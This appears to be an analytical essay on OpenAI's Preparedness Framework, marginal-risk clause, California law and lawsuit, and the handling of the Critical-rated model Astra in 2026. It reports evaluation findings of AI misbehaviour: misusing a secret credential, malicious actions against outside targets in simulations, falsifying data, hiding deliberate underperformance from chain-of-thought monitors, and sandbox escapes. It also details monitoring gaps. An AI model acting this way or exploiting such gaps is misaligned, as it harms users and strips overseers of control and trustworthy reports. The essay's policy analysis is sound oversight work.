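- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and shares information to support that claim.

Marginal risk is the risk that OpenAI's model adds to what already exists. The idea makes most sense for misuse. If a competitor published the weights of a model that could guide a novice through making a known pathogen, a terrorist whom ChatGPT refused could use that model instead. OpenAI's strict refusals would still hinder students and vaccine researchers but would prevent few attacks.

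The argument is weaker if the competitor keeps the model on its own servers, because the competitor could fix or withdraw it a week later. OpenAI's model, with its relaxed safeguards, might then be the easiest one to misuse. The third condition would require OpenAI to tighten its safeguards if the competitor improved its own, but the clause doesn't cover withdrawal of the competitor's model.

Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, warned in response to the 2025 revision that the race to the bottom was speeding up. Coggins and colleagues think the clause supports the hypothesis that developers will race to the bottom on safety unless governments regulate them. OpenAI presents the third condition as a way to protect against such a race.

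That condition requires OpenAI to remain more protective than the competitor, but doesn't say by how much. If the competitor blocked 10% of dangerous requests and OpenAI normally blocked 95%, OpenAI could drop to 11% and still meet it. If every careful developer adopted the same clause, the least careful developer would determine how far all the others could lower their safeguards. The first condition is therefore the more important protection, and OpenAI itself judges whether that condition has been met.

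The clause still has advantages over having no rule. A company under commercial pressure might weaken its safeguards anyway, and OpenAI has at least promised to do so only openly and on firm evidence. The harder problem is that OpenAI could reach the same result without using the clause. When the SAG judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers the baseline risk from other companies' models, and none of the three conditions applies to that judgement. The SAG could accept weaker safeguards because a similar model was already available, and OpenAI could treat this as an ordinary finding that it need not acknowledge publicly.

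### Relaxing safeguards for a Critical model in development

Read literally, the marginal-risk clause covers development as well as deployment. It could allow OpenAI to weaken its protections during development because a competitor had carelessly trained a Critical model, even if the competitor never released it. The change log describes a narrower rule that applies when another company "releases" such a system. The narrower rule makes more sense, because most attackers couldn't use an unreleased model in place of OpenAI's.

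Even a release elsewhere doesn't make OpenAI's own model less likely to escape. The risks of misuse overlap, since an attacker needs only one capable model, but the risks of escape mostly add up. For example, imagine that OpenAI's Critical model has a 1% chance of causing severe harm from inside the company in a given year, and a less careful competitor's model has a 5% chance. If the two are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is

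1 − (0.99 × 0.95) = 5.95%

If OpenAI relaxed its containment until its own chance was 3%, it would still be safer than the competitor and could meet the third condition. But the combined chance would rise to

1 − (0.97 × 0.95) = 7.85%

That is about a third higher, which seems clearly a meaningful increase, so the first condition should forbid it. If applied honestly, the clause would almost never allow weaker safeguards against a misaligned model.

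How much danger the theft of OpenAI's weights would add depends on what the competitor has released. If anyone can download an equally capable model for free, the theft adds little. If the competitor only sells access, the thief would gain a version that nobody monitors. It is also unclear whether the clause covers security controls, because OpenAI sometimes counts them as "safeguards" and sometimes lists them separately.

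OpenAI would probably be most tempted to use the clause for AI self-improvement. It could argue that halting would let a careless competitor take the lead, so continuing with weaker safeguards would reduce the overall risk. This might be true if the competitor were reckless enough. But any leading developer could make the same argument about any competitor, and nobody could check it in time. If OpenAI accepted it, the halt would fail when competition was fiercest, which is when a company is most likely to skimp on safeguards.

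The marginal-risk clause probably can't suspend the halt on developing a Critical model, because it only adjusts the level of safeguards. It could shorten the halt by lowering the standard that OpenAI has to specify to end it. If OpenAI wrote a weak standard from the start, there would be no adjustment to acknowledge. OpenAI would also struggle to compare its safeguards with the competitor's, because developers seldom publish full details of how they contain unreleased models.

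### Does the framework guarantee anything?

Coggins and colleagues answer no, based on what they call an affordance analysis. Affordance theory comes from ecological psychology, and researchers use it to study how an object's design makes some actions easier than others. For instance, a speed bump discourages fast driving, while a locked gate refuses entry. The model they use sorts a policy's provisions in a similar way. People can work around provisions that allow, encourage, discourage or request an action, but not those that demand or refuse one.

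They applied this model to the provisions that govern OpenAI's leadership, the SAG and the board's safety committee. They also compared the areas OpenAI tracks with the MIT AI Risk Repository, which sorts more than 1,600 risks from published research into 24 groups. By their count, OpenAI requests evaluation of some risks in three of those groups and research in three more.

That count is weak evidence about how well OpenAI handles severe harm, because the 24 groups include unequal performance across social groups and environmental damage, which are real problems but mostly belong in other policies. The findings about decision-making are more useful. The firmest provision in the analysis, and the only one in either of its two strongest classes, restricts the safety group. It is the sentence about filibustering, which the analysis says "refuses" the SAG any power to block the leadership.

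The paper correctly concludes that the framework guarantees no risk mitigation practices, but almost no company policy could meet that standard. One reason it gives is that the framework is "materially nothing more than a PDF file". That would also be true of a much firmer policy, such as one that required the board to approve every Critical model in advance. It is also hard to see how a sentence in a PDF can prohibit anything if no sentence in it can require anything. Perhaps the difference is that the chief executive can ignore the document and the SAG can't.

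Coggins and colleagues acknowledge three limits. They studied one framework, they considered only three groups of decision-makers, and they didn't systematically examine how the framework interacts with its surroundings, including regulation. They published in September 2025, before California's law took effect. The last limit has since become the most important, because a law can require a company to do what its own framework only requests.

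### What the law adds

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) has applied since January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and it forbids misleading claims about compliance. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The Act lets developers choose their own thresholds and safeguards, so how strictly it binds them depends on what they commit to in their frameworks.

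The watchdog group the Midas Project argued that the Act had made OpenAI's safety commitments legally binding when it accused the company over GPT-5.3-Codex (Fortune, 2026). That argument has been harder to apply to the Preparedness Framework since May 2026, because OpenAI now names its Frontier Governance Framework as the relevant document under the Act. OpenAI also uses that document for the EU's voluntary code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

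| | Preparedness Framework (2025) | Frontier Governance Framework (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Role | OpenAI's own policy | The framework OpenAI names for California's Act and the EU code |
| High and Critical in biology and cybersecurity | Thresholds with specific duties | Nearly the same wording, as Tiers 2 and 3 |
| AI self-improvement | High and Critical thresholds | Part of "loss of control", with different tests |
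| Persuasion | Removed | "Harmful manipulation", with no tiers described |
| Halt to development at Critical | Yes | No |
| Marginal-risk clause | Yes | No |
| Deadline for publishing changes | None | 30 days for material changes |

OpenAI promises in the legal document to reduce risks to "acceptable levels", taking a model's tier into account, but doesn't set specific duties for each tier. The document doesn't include the disputed sentence about safeguards against misalignment, so the Midas Project would find it harder to make the same accusation today.

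For self-improvement, even the definitions in the legal document and the Preparedness Framework differ. In the legal document, a model reaches the top tier for loss of control if it outperforms the most expert humans on most complex projects, works autonomously for long periods and is stealthy enough that monitoring can't rule out evasion. A superhuman research agent that was easy to monitor would be Critical under the Preparedness Framework but might not reach the legal document's top tier. The legal document also has no test for the pace of AI research.

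The Preparedness Framework covers little of what happens during development. OpenAI applies the framework's processes to models it has deployed externally and, "in some cases", to internal risks from a model that evades oversight. A model with Critical capability that is still in training could fall outside the framework entirely, unless it was already trying to evade oversight.

The legal document is stricter on marginal risk, at least as written, since it has no clause that lets OpenAI lower its safeguards because a competitor has. OpenAI could relax its safeguards under the marginal-risk clause in its own policy and still have to show California and the EU that the remaining risk was acceptable. But OpenAI also decides what counts as acceptable, and could presumably take other companies' models into account when it does.

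A regulator might still try to connect the two documents, because OpenAI writes that they "together describe OpenAI's practices". OpenAI also refers readers to the Preparedness Framework's appendix on decision-making for more detail about how it approves deployments, but this reference doesn't cover the halt clause. The appendix therefore has the strongest claim to legal force of any part of the older policy, which is odd because it lets the chief executive decide without the SAG.

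Laws that enforce a company's own promises also give companies a reason to promise less. The Frontier Governance Framework shows some signs of this. For example, OpenAI writes that it "may" consult outside experts, and nobody could prove in court that it had broken that statement. But the Act makes it harder to weaken promises quietly, because OpenAI must publish and justify material changes.

In an August 2025 letter, OpenAI (2025) urged California to treat developers as compliant with state requirements if they signed the EU code or a safety agreement with a US federal agency. The EU code is stricter than OpenAI's legal document about continuing development when risks are unacceptable, so this wasn't simply a request for weaker rules. The federal agreement could have been much weaker, depending on its terms.

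### California's suit

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident. The state opened an investigation after the attack and now calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" given OpenAI's poor security practices, according to *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026). *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (Scripps News, 2026) reports that the suit also accuses the company of making deceptive safety claims.

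The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on older and broader laws against unfair competition and public nuisances, not on the Transparency in Frontier AI Act. Its introduction alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" but doesn't name the Preparedness Framework. The framework could still become evidence, and its usefulness would depend on the claim.

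The framework would matter least to a public nuisance claim, where the state can argue that OpenAI's conduct endangers the public whatever the company had promised. It would matter more to a deception claim, because customers and the public may rely on a published commitment. The framework would help the state's case if the state could show that OpenAI promised security controls for High models during development and didn't have them.

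The unfairness claim could have the largest consequences for the High and Critical thresholds. According to *Vinyas's Shortform* (Vinyas, 2026), the state argues that OpenAI acted unfairly by developing highly capable models without safeguards that matched the risk. The Preparedness Framework requires safeguards during development only for models that have reached Critical or that OpenAI expects to reach it, and as of July OpenAI hadn't designated any model Critical. A court that accepted the state's argument could require such safeguards at lower capability levels too. Because the state is asking for an injunction, OpenAI's leadership might then face a duty it couldn't waive.

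The court would need to distinguish carefully between safeguards. The California Attorney General complains that OpenAI deliberately removes protections while it trains and tests its models. Testing for dangerous capabilities requires removing some of them. The stronger complaint is that OpenAI removed the model's refusals without adequately containing and monitoring the model. The state alleges that OpenAI missed signs of earlier escapes and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. The state also says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

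The state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation by answering subpoenas with public information, blog posts and heavily summarised or redacted messages. In the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI commits to documenting the reports it gives the SAG and the group's decisions and reasoning. If the SAG reviewed the July evaluation, those records could show whether anyone had warned the leadership about it. It would also be useful to know if the SAG didn't review the evaluation, because the group decides doubtful cases about which models the framework covers.

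## What happened when Astra reached the Critical threshold?

In August 2026 OpenAI stopped some of its work on Astra but continued the rest. It designated the model Critical for cybersecurity on 1 September and released it two days later. Under the halt clause, OpenAI had committed to stop developing a Critical model until it had specified protections that would meet a Critical standard. Whether it kept that commitment depends mostly on when Astra began to count as Critical and whether the security requirements OpenAI wrote that summer amounted to a Critical standard.

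### From the first warning to release

On the night of 6 August, after a few days of testing, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra. It announced this the next day, along with stricter security for the model, such as isolated test environments and stronger encryption of the weights. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet the new requirements and extended monitoring to every use of Astra as an agent, including in training and evaluation. The monitors read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works, and can call on security staff to interrupt the model.

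A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had volunteered its plan to delay the release. Axios suggested that this might be the first time a frontier lab had committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber concerns. In February, by contrast, Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause training, arguing that a pause by one developer could make the world less safe if others carried on without strong protections. In mid-August it said that its most capable models wouldn't need a pause as long as the safeguards in its 186-page report were in place, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

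OpenAI was already restricting its research because of the Hugging Face incident in July, so the summer's pauses had two separate causes. OpenAI described most of the pauses on 18 August and added details on 1 September.

| Work | What OpenAI did | When the work resumed |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier models in research clusters that could run code or use tools with internet access | Paused it immediately after the July incident | Case by case, under new controls |
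| Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release, including some Astra training | Paused it for two weeks after the July incident | After the two weeks, on a smaller scale |
| The largest planned reinforcement learning run | Held it back while setting stricter requirements | 28 August |
| Astra work that didn't meet the new security requirements | Paused it from 7 August | As each workload met the requirements |
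| Some smaller experimental training runs | Held them back | Still on hold on 1 September |
| Astra training and evaluation that met the requirements | Let it continue | Not applicable |

Of these restrictions, OpenAI explicitly described only the pause on non-compliant Astra work as a response to the Critical finding. It linked the two-week pause to the July incident and gave no exact dates, so part of that pause may have been over before anyone at the company suspected that Astra was Critical.

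OpenAI estimated that the new monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of the model activity it covered. The company aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting something worrying. For the most serious alerts, staff then had another 30 minutes to either establish that it was a false alarm or pause the work. A model could therefore keep acting for up to an hour after the first detection, even if OpenAI met both time limits.

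OpenAI restarted the large reinforcement learning run on 28 August, once the new requirements for its training environment were in place. Four days later it announced that Astra met the Critical threshold, and on 3 September it released the model as GPT-6 Astra.

### The evidence for the designation

OpenAI reported that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tested. ExploitBench is a public test of whether a model can turn known flaws into working exploits. It uses 41 flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. For each flaw, the model receives the vulnerable source code, a short description and the maintainers' fix, but no example exploit. The model has five attempts and earns full marks for a flaw if any of them lets it run code of its choice.

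This score is weaker evidence that Astra reached the Critical threshold than it looks. The flaws are public, so Astra may have learned about some of them in training. OpenAI found that in one task, Astra failed to exploit the intended flaw, then recalled a different published flaw and succeeded with that. The test also supplies the flaws, whereas the Critical threshold concerns zero-days, which a model has to find itself.

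Because of the contamination, OpenAI built its own version from 20 high-severity V8 flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra managed to run its own code far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and used far fewer tokens. It also found and used two zero-days, although OpenAI had designed the test around known flaws. OpenAI tested a version of Astra with the permissions it gives to vetted security professionals, so ordinary customers couldn't reproduce these results.

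OpenAI also tested the models on a wider range of software than V8. Sandbox Bench, an internal test, has 22 targets modelled on components that OpenAI uses in its own systems. Astra broke ten of them and Sol broke one. All but one of the software flaws in this test were zero-days, so at least nine of Astra's successes presumably involved flaws that the maintainers didn't know about. But OpenAI doesn't describe these components as hardened, and it doesn't rely on them for its security because it surrounds them with further layers of protection.

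The strongest evidence came from tests that OpenAI's security experts supervised. They gave Astra a goal, the source code of a widely used product, standard research tools, web access and up to 64 subagents. The experts watched for safety problems and checked the results, but OpenAI forbade them to offer ideas or steer the research.

- Against a hardened browser, Astra produced a working exploit after 29 hours. The experts then found that this build lacked some of the protections in the public version and asked Astra to adapt its exploit to the official release, which took another 12 hours.
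- Against a hardened operating system, Astra found several unknown flaws and within 12 hours had gone from an ordinary user account to full control of the machine.

OpenAI withheld the names of both products and reported the flaws to their maintainers.

### Whether the evidence fits the threshold's wording

OpenAI said that its investigation "all together" led to the designation. It didn't say whether Astra had met the Critical condition about zero-day exploits or the other one, about novel attack strategies. OpenAI's short description of Astra follows the zero-day condition, which requires a model working on its own to produce exploits of "all severity levels" for "many" hardened critical systems.

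The evidence on severity is good. Sol stayed at High in July because it produced no working exploit of critical severity in OpenAI's tests. Astra's browser exploit escaped the browser's protections and ran commands on the host computer, which is about as serious as a browser exploit can be.

The evidence on autonomy is also good, although a person did intervene slightly. They noticed that the first browser build was missing some protections and told Astra to try again. This intervention concerned the goal, and Astra did the technical work itself.

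The "many" requirement is harder to establish. OpenAI's experts reported success against one browser and one operating system, and the V8 flaws concern another part of browser software. On a strict reading, these results cover only a few systems. Most of the evidence of breadth comes from the security company Irregular, which tested Astra on 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. OpenAI reports that Astra solved 86 of them, compared with 34 for Sol. Astra found zero-days in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. One of the database flaws would let someone without an account read and change data in a widely used system. This was a considerable advance on Sol, whose database exploit in Irregular's earlier tests had required an account.

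However, Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. The apparent conflict with OpenAI's own results may arise because the two organisations define "hardened" differently, and OpenAI's experts gave Astra a great deal of time and many subagents. The word "fully" also doesn't appear in the threshold. By Irregular's standard, one could still argue that Astra had beaten only one or two hardened systems, which is too few to count as "many".

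Irregular's tests are also relevant to the condition about novel strategies. Astra completed nine of ten long attack scenarios at least once, with an average success rate of 59%, while Sol completed six, with an average of 27%. This is strong evidence that Astra could carry out long operations, but the published results don't establish how novel its strategies were or how well hardened the targets were.

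OpenAI was right to designate Astra Critical, since a mistaken designation mainly causes delay and inconvenience, while a missed one could do far more harm. But it was surer of the result than it should have been. It said that Astra "meets" the threshold, whereas it had usually said only that it was "treating" earlier models as High. The threshold refers to "many" systems, and OpenAI didn't explain how many would have been enough.

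### Safeguards against misuse

OpenAI planned its protections around three disasters that a malicious user might cause with Astra: an exploit that spreads by itself through a widely used system, the disruption of critical infrastructure, and an intrusion into the international financial system that costs billions of dollars. The framework's definition of severe harm starts at hundreds of billions, so at least one of these disasters could be much smaller than the framework required OpenAI to prepare for.

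Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The 95% confidence intervals are 88.4–94.4% and 53.9–64.1%, so chance doesn't explain the difference. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Sol, because OpenAI had AI models write the prompts and told them to defeat earlier GPT models. To check that Astra hadn't just learned to recognise the attacks, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker model that it hadn't used to produce Astra's training data.

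About one request in twelve still got past Astra's refusals. To stop those, OpenAI relies on the same kinds of classifiers and monitors that it uses for GPT-5.6. For accounts it considers higher risk, it also makes Astra refuse most requests that could serve either attack or defence.

OpenAI's automated search found new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits, and the company says it added mitigations for them. Four private organisations also tried to break the safeguards. They could see which layer had stopped each attempt, which a real attacker couldn't, but none found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria. The criteria required a jailbreak to unlock prohibited help, and OpenAI also measured how much it weakened the model's abilities. The UK AI Security Institute broke the safeguards of GPT-5.3-Codex in about ten hours. Astra's result looks much better, but the two aren't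 directly comparable because OpenAI doesn't report how many hours the four organisations spent.

Limits on access probably reduce the risk of misuse more than refusals do. OpenAI gives vetted defenders a more permissive version of Astra through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Its tests show how much this changes what a user gets:

| Task | Astra with standard access | Astra with Daybreak Blue |
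|---|---|---|
| Creating a proof-of-concept exploit | 2.4% completed | 92% completed |
| Simulating attacks to test a system's defences | 7.4% completed | 76.9% completed |

At launch, OpenAI opened advanced cybersecurity work only to a small group of testers, with Daybreak Blue users to follow. Most customers therefore got a model that rarely used the abilities that made it Critical. This protection depends on the vetting, because a criminal who took over a trusted account would gain access to most of those abilities. OpenAI includes hijacked accounts in its threat model and requires individual Daybreak Blue members to turn on stronger account security.

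OpenAI acknowledged that the limits would also prevent some legitimate work by agencies and businesses trying to fix their own weaknesses, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*. Fouad Matin, an OpenAI researcher, told reporters that the same capabilities could "make attackers more effective" without appropriate safeguards. This trade-off matters because Astra found zero-days in software that people were already using, and someone else could have found them first.

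### Safeguards against Astra's own actions

OpenAI relies first on Astra's alignment, and then on monitoring, to prevent harm that no user asked for. Astra did better than Sol in OpenAI's own alignment tests. It attacked none of the decoy systems in one test, while Sol, running without its production safeguards, had tried to compromise them in more than half of runs. When OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff with each model, its monitor flagged 34 serious cases of misaligned behaviour by Astra and 73 by Sol. In one of Astra's cases, a user asked for help with duplicate notifications, and the model took a secret credential from a running service and used it to read Slack messages.

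Outside testing by the UK AI Security Institute was less reassuring. The institute put Astra in simulations of hard cybersecurity tests where internet access seemed to be available by accident. When the instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs, or 12%. When the instructions ruled out internet use more explicitly, it took such actions in 2 of 500 runs. Because these were simulations, nobody was harmed. In the runs the institute examined most closely, Astra regularly considered whether an action was within scope, but often went ahead anyway.

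Astra also often considered whether the environment was a simulation, so it might behave better when it believes the targets are real. The institute couldn't tell whether it would, and was still running follow-up experiments when OpenAI released the model. OpenAI could have waited for those experiments. The pathway the institute tested was central to OpenAI's threat model, which lists unauthorised action against a real outside target among the harms to prevent.

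Apollo Research had three days to test a near-final version of Astra. In one task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. But in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on the reasoning setting, Astra wrote that it might be in a test. Apollo concluded that such low rates of misbehaviour are not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment. Six days after the release, OpenAI revised its account of its alignment tests to emphasise their limits more, and noted that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish that Astra is reliable in other settings.

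If alignment fails, monitoring has to catch the failure, and OpenAI found Astra harder to monitor than Sol. Astra reveals less in its chain of thought and has much more control over it. Monitors that could see both Astra's actions and its reasoning still caught nearly all the sabotage in OpenAI's tests. OpenAI's production system was less reliable because it sometimes failed to give a sabotage attempt the highest priority, which alerts the security team.

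In a different test, Astra was told to score badly on purpose and hide it. A monitor of its chain of thought caught fewer than 11% of cases on one set of questions, though the same monitor had caught nearly all of Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably detect such behaviour. This matters for the whole framework because capability tests are part of the basis for placing Astra below Critical in biology and below High in AI self-improvement, although OpenAI has no evidence that Astra deliberately underperformed in them.

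OpenAI disclosed the loss of monitorability on the day of the release, in both its short summary and the full system card. It argued that Astra's better alignment made the model safe enough to deploy anyway. The argument is reasonable for ordinary customers, who get restricted cyber abilities and a monitor that can often stop the model. It is less convincing for use inside OpenAI or by trusted testers, where Astra can do more.

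### OpenAI's conduct against the text of the framework

The 2025 framework has several provisions that applied to Astra, and OpenAI's record differs between them.

| Provision | What OpenAI did | Does it fit the text? |
|---|---|---|
| Add safeguards during development if OpenAI forecasts that a model will reach Critical | Gave its first public warning when it already couldn't rule out Critical | Unclear |
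| Halt further development of a Critical model | Paused Astra work that fell short of new security requirements and let the rest continue | Only partly, if the duty began on 7 August |
| Specify protections that would meet a Critical standard before resuming | Set requirements before restarting its largest run, but didn't publish them as a Critical standard | Possibly |
| Sufficiently minimize the risk during development | Applied much stronger controls, but announced a finding of sufficiency only for the release | OpenAI hasn't shown it |
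| Sufficiently minimize the risk before deployment | Reached that finding before the release | Yes, in OpenAI's judgement |
| Update the framework before having a Critical model, which OpenAI expected but didn't promise | Was still rewriting it when it released Astra | No |

The deployment process is the part of the framework that OpenAI most clearly followed. Staff wrote a Safeguards Report, the Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership decided that the safeguards were sufficient for a public launch. OpenAI published a summary of the report but not the group's recommendation.

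OpenAI wrote that the framework required safeguards for internal use of Astra because of its "cyber capabilities and ability to act autonomously". Citing both fits the narrower interpretation OpenAI had defended for GPT-5.3-Codex, under which High cyber capability alone didn't require such safeguards. Astra needed them under either interpretation. OpenAI required new versions to pass an alignment evaluation and a period of restricted use before staff could use them more widely as coding agents.

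### Was it a halt?

OpenAI paused selected work on Astra. On 18 August, some of the model's training was still running, while a "significant number" of other workloads were on hold until security improved. A complete halt to further development would also have stopped that training, unless it was meant only to make Astra safer.

In one respect OpenAI went further than a narrow reading of the halt clause required. The large run it held back was for future versions of Astra, so the restrictions extended beyond the model it was about to release. It also allowed the remaining work to continue only under strict controls. This approach directs the pause at the work most likely to cause harm, and it may well have been safer than stopping everything for a week and then resuming under the old conditions. But OpenAI had promised to halt development until it had specified adequate protections, and nothing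 in the framework allowed it to choose which parts to stop.

OpenAI's best defence is that it didn't conclude that Astra was Critical until shortly before 1 September. By then it had set its requirements and restarted the large run under them, so there was nothing left to halt. On this view, the August pauses were a precaution OpenAI took before it had to. Boaz Barak, a safety researcher at the company, wrote on 7 August that he was "proud that we are erring on the side of caution". Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk*, also judged that OpenAI's steps followed the framework's rules for a model this capable. That judgement came on the day of the announcement, before OpenAI had disclosed how much of the work would continue.

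The opposing argument is that a model reaches Critical when it has the capability, whether or not OpenAI has formally classified it. By 6 August, OpenAI already couldn't rule out that Astra was Critical, and it had said in May that it had treated models as crossing a threshold when it couldn't rule that out. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, wrote that the framework had committed OpenAI to pausing development once a model reached the threshold, and that the company had paused only some aspects of training. She didn't accuse OpenAI of a breach, but by her description of the framework, a partial pause wouldn't be enough.

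Forlini's report also makes the 1 September designation date harder to defend. She wrote on 18 August that OpenAI had "determined" that Astra posed a Critical risk, and that its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had spoken to reporters as though the model had already met the threshold. OpenAI's written announcement that day cited only preliminary evidence that Astra "may" meet it. If Forlini described the briefing accurately, OpenAI regarded Astra as Critical two weeks before it made the designation and ten days before it restarted its largest run.

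The date matters less if OpenAI had already specified adequate protections by 7 August, because the halt clause would then have required nothing further. OpenAI had some requirements by that day, since it used them to decide which Astra work to pause. But on 18 August it wrote that in the weeks since the July incident it had "defined and started implementing" stronger security requirements, which suggests that the work was still in progress. It also didn't say that the requirements of 7 August would meet a Critical standard.

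On 1 September, OpenAI published the nearest thing to a standard, a description of the "safeguards required for critical capabilities". These must "robustly prevent" malicious users from developing certain exploits or attacking hardened targets, and must "rapidly detect and contain" harmful actions by the model itself. The aims are sensible, but OpenAI didn't state how robust or how rapid the safeguards had to be. It also published them four days after restarting its largest run. OpenAI had set "higher bars" for that run's training environment before the restart, so it probably had a more detailed internal specification. The order of events for that run therefore fits the clause, but nobody outside the company can tell whether the same is true of the Astra training that continued through August.

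On the public evidence, OpenAI followed the purpose of the halt clause more closely than its wording. It delayed valuable work, tightened its security considerably and restarted its largest run only under stricter requirements. But if "cannot rule out" is enough to trigger the clause, the duty to halt should have begun on 7 August, and a selective pause was less than OpenAI had promised. The company could refute this by showing, for example with a dated internal document, that a specification for Critical models existed before any Astra training continued under the new rules.

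The Midas Project, the watchdog that had challenged OpenAI over GPT-5.3-Codex, made a different complaint about Astra. It alleged that OpenAI had promised to publish risk assessments, including for "loss of control", but hadn't done so (Forlini, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, 14 September 2026). Loss of control is a category in the legal-compliance document, not in the Preparedness Framework. Even if the allegation is true, it wouldn't settle whether OpenAI should have halted Astra's training.

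### The update that came too late

Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported on 18 August 2026 that OpenAI was still rewriting the framework. The company released Astra 16 days later under the old version. OpenAI had never promised to finish the update first, so this wasn't a breach, but it is the clearest difference between what the company foresaw and what happened.

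OpenAI had some warning. It had been treating its leading models as High in cybersecurity since February, and by July Sol could find unknown flaws in commercial products. Even an outline of the Critical standard, written that spring, would have given OpenAI something to compare the August requirements with.

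## Has OpenAI now specified the safeguards a Critical model needs during development?

OpenAI has specified these safeguards only in part. Since releasing Astra, it has described how it contains and monitors frontier models during training, which covers much of what a Critical standard for cybersecurity would need. But none of these descriptions sets a Critical standard, and by early December 2026 OpenAI appeared not to have published a new version of the Preparedness Framework.

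The wording of High and Critical therefore seems unchanged since April 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety report for two models released on 17 November, still groups its tests by whether they assess High or Critical capability, under the same three Tracked Categories. OpenAI's *Safety* news page for 7 October to 9 November includes a revision of the Model Spec, which describes how OpenAI's models should behave, but no new framework. OpenAI could have changed the framework without announcing it, though that seems unlikely for a policy it relies on at every major release.

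OpenAI has been slow to rewrite its policy. On 18 August, it said that its newer systems had outgrown the existing one, which it had largely written in 2023 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). More than 15 weeks later, it was apparently still using that policy to classify those systems.

### Later models at Critical

OpenAI had expected to update the framework before it had any Critical models. By mid-November it had released at least four: GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6 Cyber, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol.

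On 5 November, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of GPT-6 Astra tuned for security work, to selected customers in an access programme called Daybreak Red. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated the model Critical, whereas its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Cyber, was rated High. The new rating was almost inevitable, because extra security training was unlikely to make Astra worse at security work.

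OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Cyber reproduced 1,724 vulnerabilities in Linux and wrote working exploits for 948 of them, compared with 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol using the same research setup. It also documented 81 previously unknown, high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser. These results don't settle how many systems count as "many" in the Critical threshold. The Linux flaws were apparently known already, so exploits for them aren't zero-days, and the 81 Firefox flaws are all in one product.

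Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's determinations that both November models are Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology and chemistry. GPT-6.2 Astra, but not Sol, is also High in AI self-improvement, and is the first model at that level that OpenAI has released.

The biology rating is probably right. Mowshowitz notes that scores fell slightly on the High-level tests and rose a little on the Critical-level tests. He doubts that the models should be rated Critical in biology but isn't confident, partly because a model might deliberately underperform. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an outside assessment, describes mixed changes relative to earlier models but no sudden jump.

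Mowshowitz would worry more about biology if the models weren't already Critical in cybersecurity. That is reasonable to the extent that the same protections cover both risks, as containment and monitoring do. The overlap is smaller when an employee misuses a model's knowledge of pathogens, because that person needs no exploit and may have permission to use the model.

OpenAI's flagship model and the cheaper model released beside it are now at the Critical level. The 2025 framework also requires additional safeguards during development for any model OpenAI forecasts will reach Critical, and OpenAI could hardly avoid forecasting that for their successors. A Critical standard for cybersecurity would therefore apply to most of OpenAI's frontier research.

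OpenAI has since taken or proposed four measures that affect development. None of them depends on a Critical designation.

| Date in 2026 | Measure | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 September to 1 October | Pause | Training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models | A single action, now over |
| 28 September | Guidelines for safety cases | Any frontier reinforcement learning run, before it continues | An aspiration, with initial guidelines |
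| 18 November | Three-stage scheme | Frontier models in research, internal deployment and external deployment | A description of current practice |
| 30 November | Shared thresholds | Frontier models of every developer that agrees | A proposal |

### The pause in September

On 20 September, 19 days after designating Astra Critical, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models. It resumed on 1 October. OpenAI explained in November that a research model had gained limited access to the internet.

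This was closer to a real halt than the selective pauses of August. It also stopped evaluation, which the framework's halt clause doesn't clearly cover. Including evaluation was sensible because the Hugging Face incident in July had begun in one.

An incident prompted the pause, however, whereas the halt clause depends on capability. The clause requires a halt for a Critical model that has never misbehaved, but not for a High model that escapes its sandbox. There are good reasons to stop in both cases, because a capability threshold can give warning before anything goes wrong, and an escape shows that the protections have failed, whatever the model's official level. The 2025 framework has no rule for halting after an incident, so OpenAI's decision in September was a matter of judgement, and the next such decision will be too unless the new version adds one.

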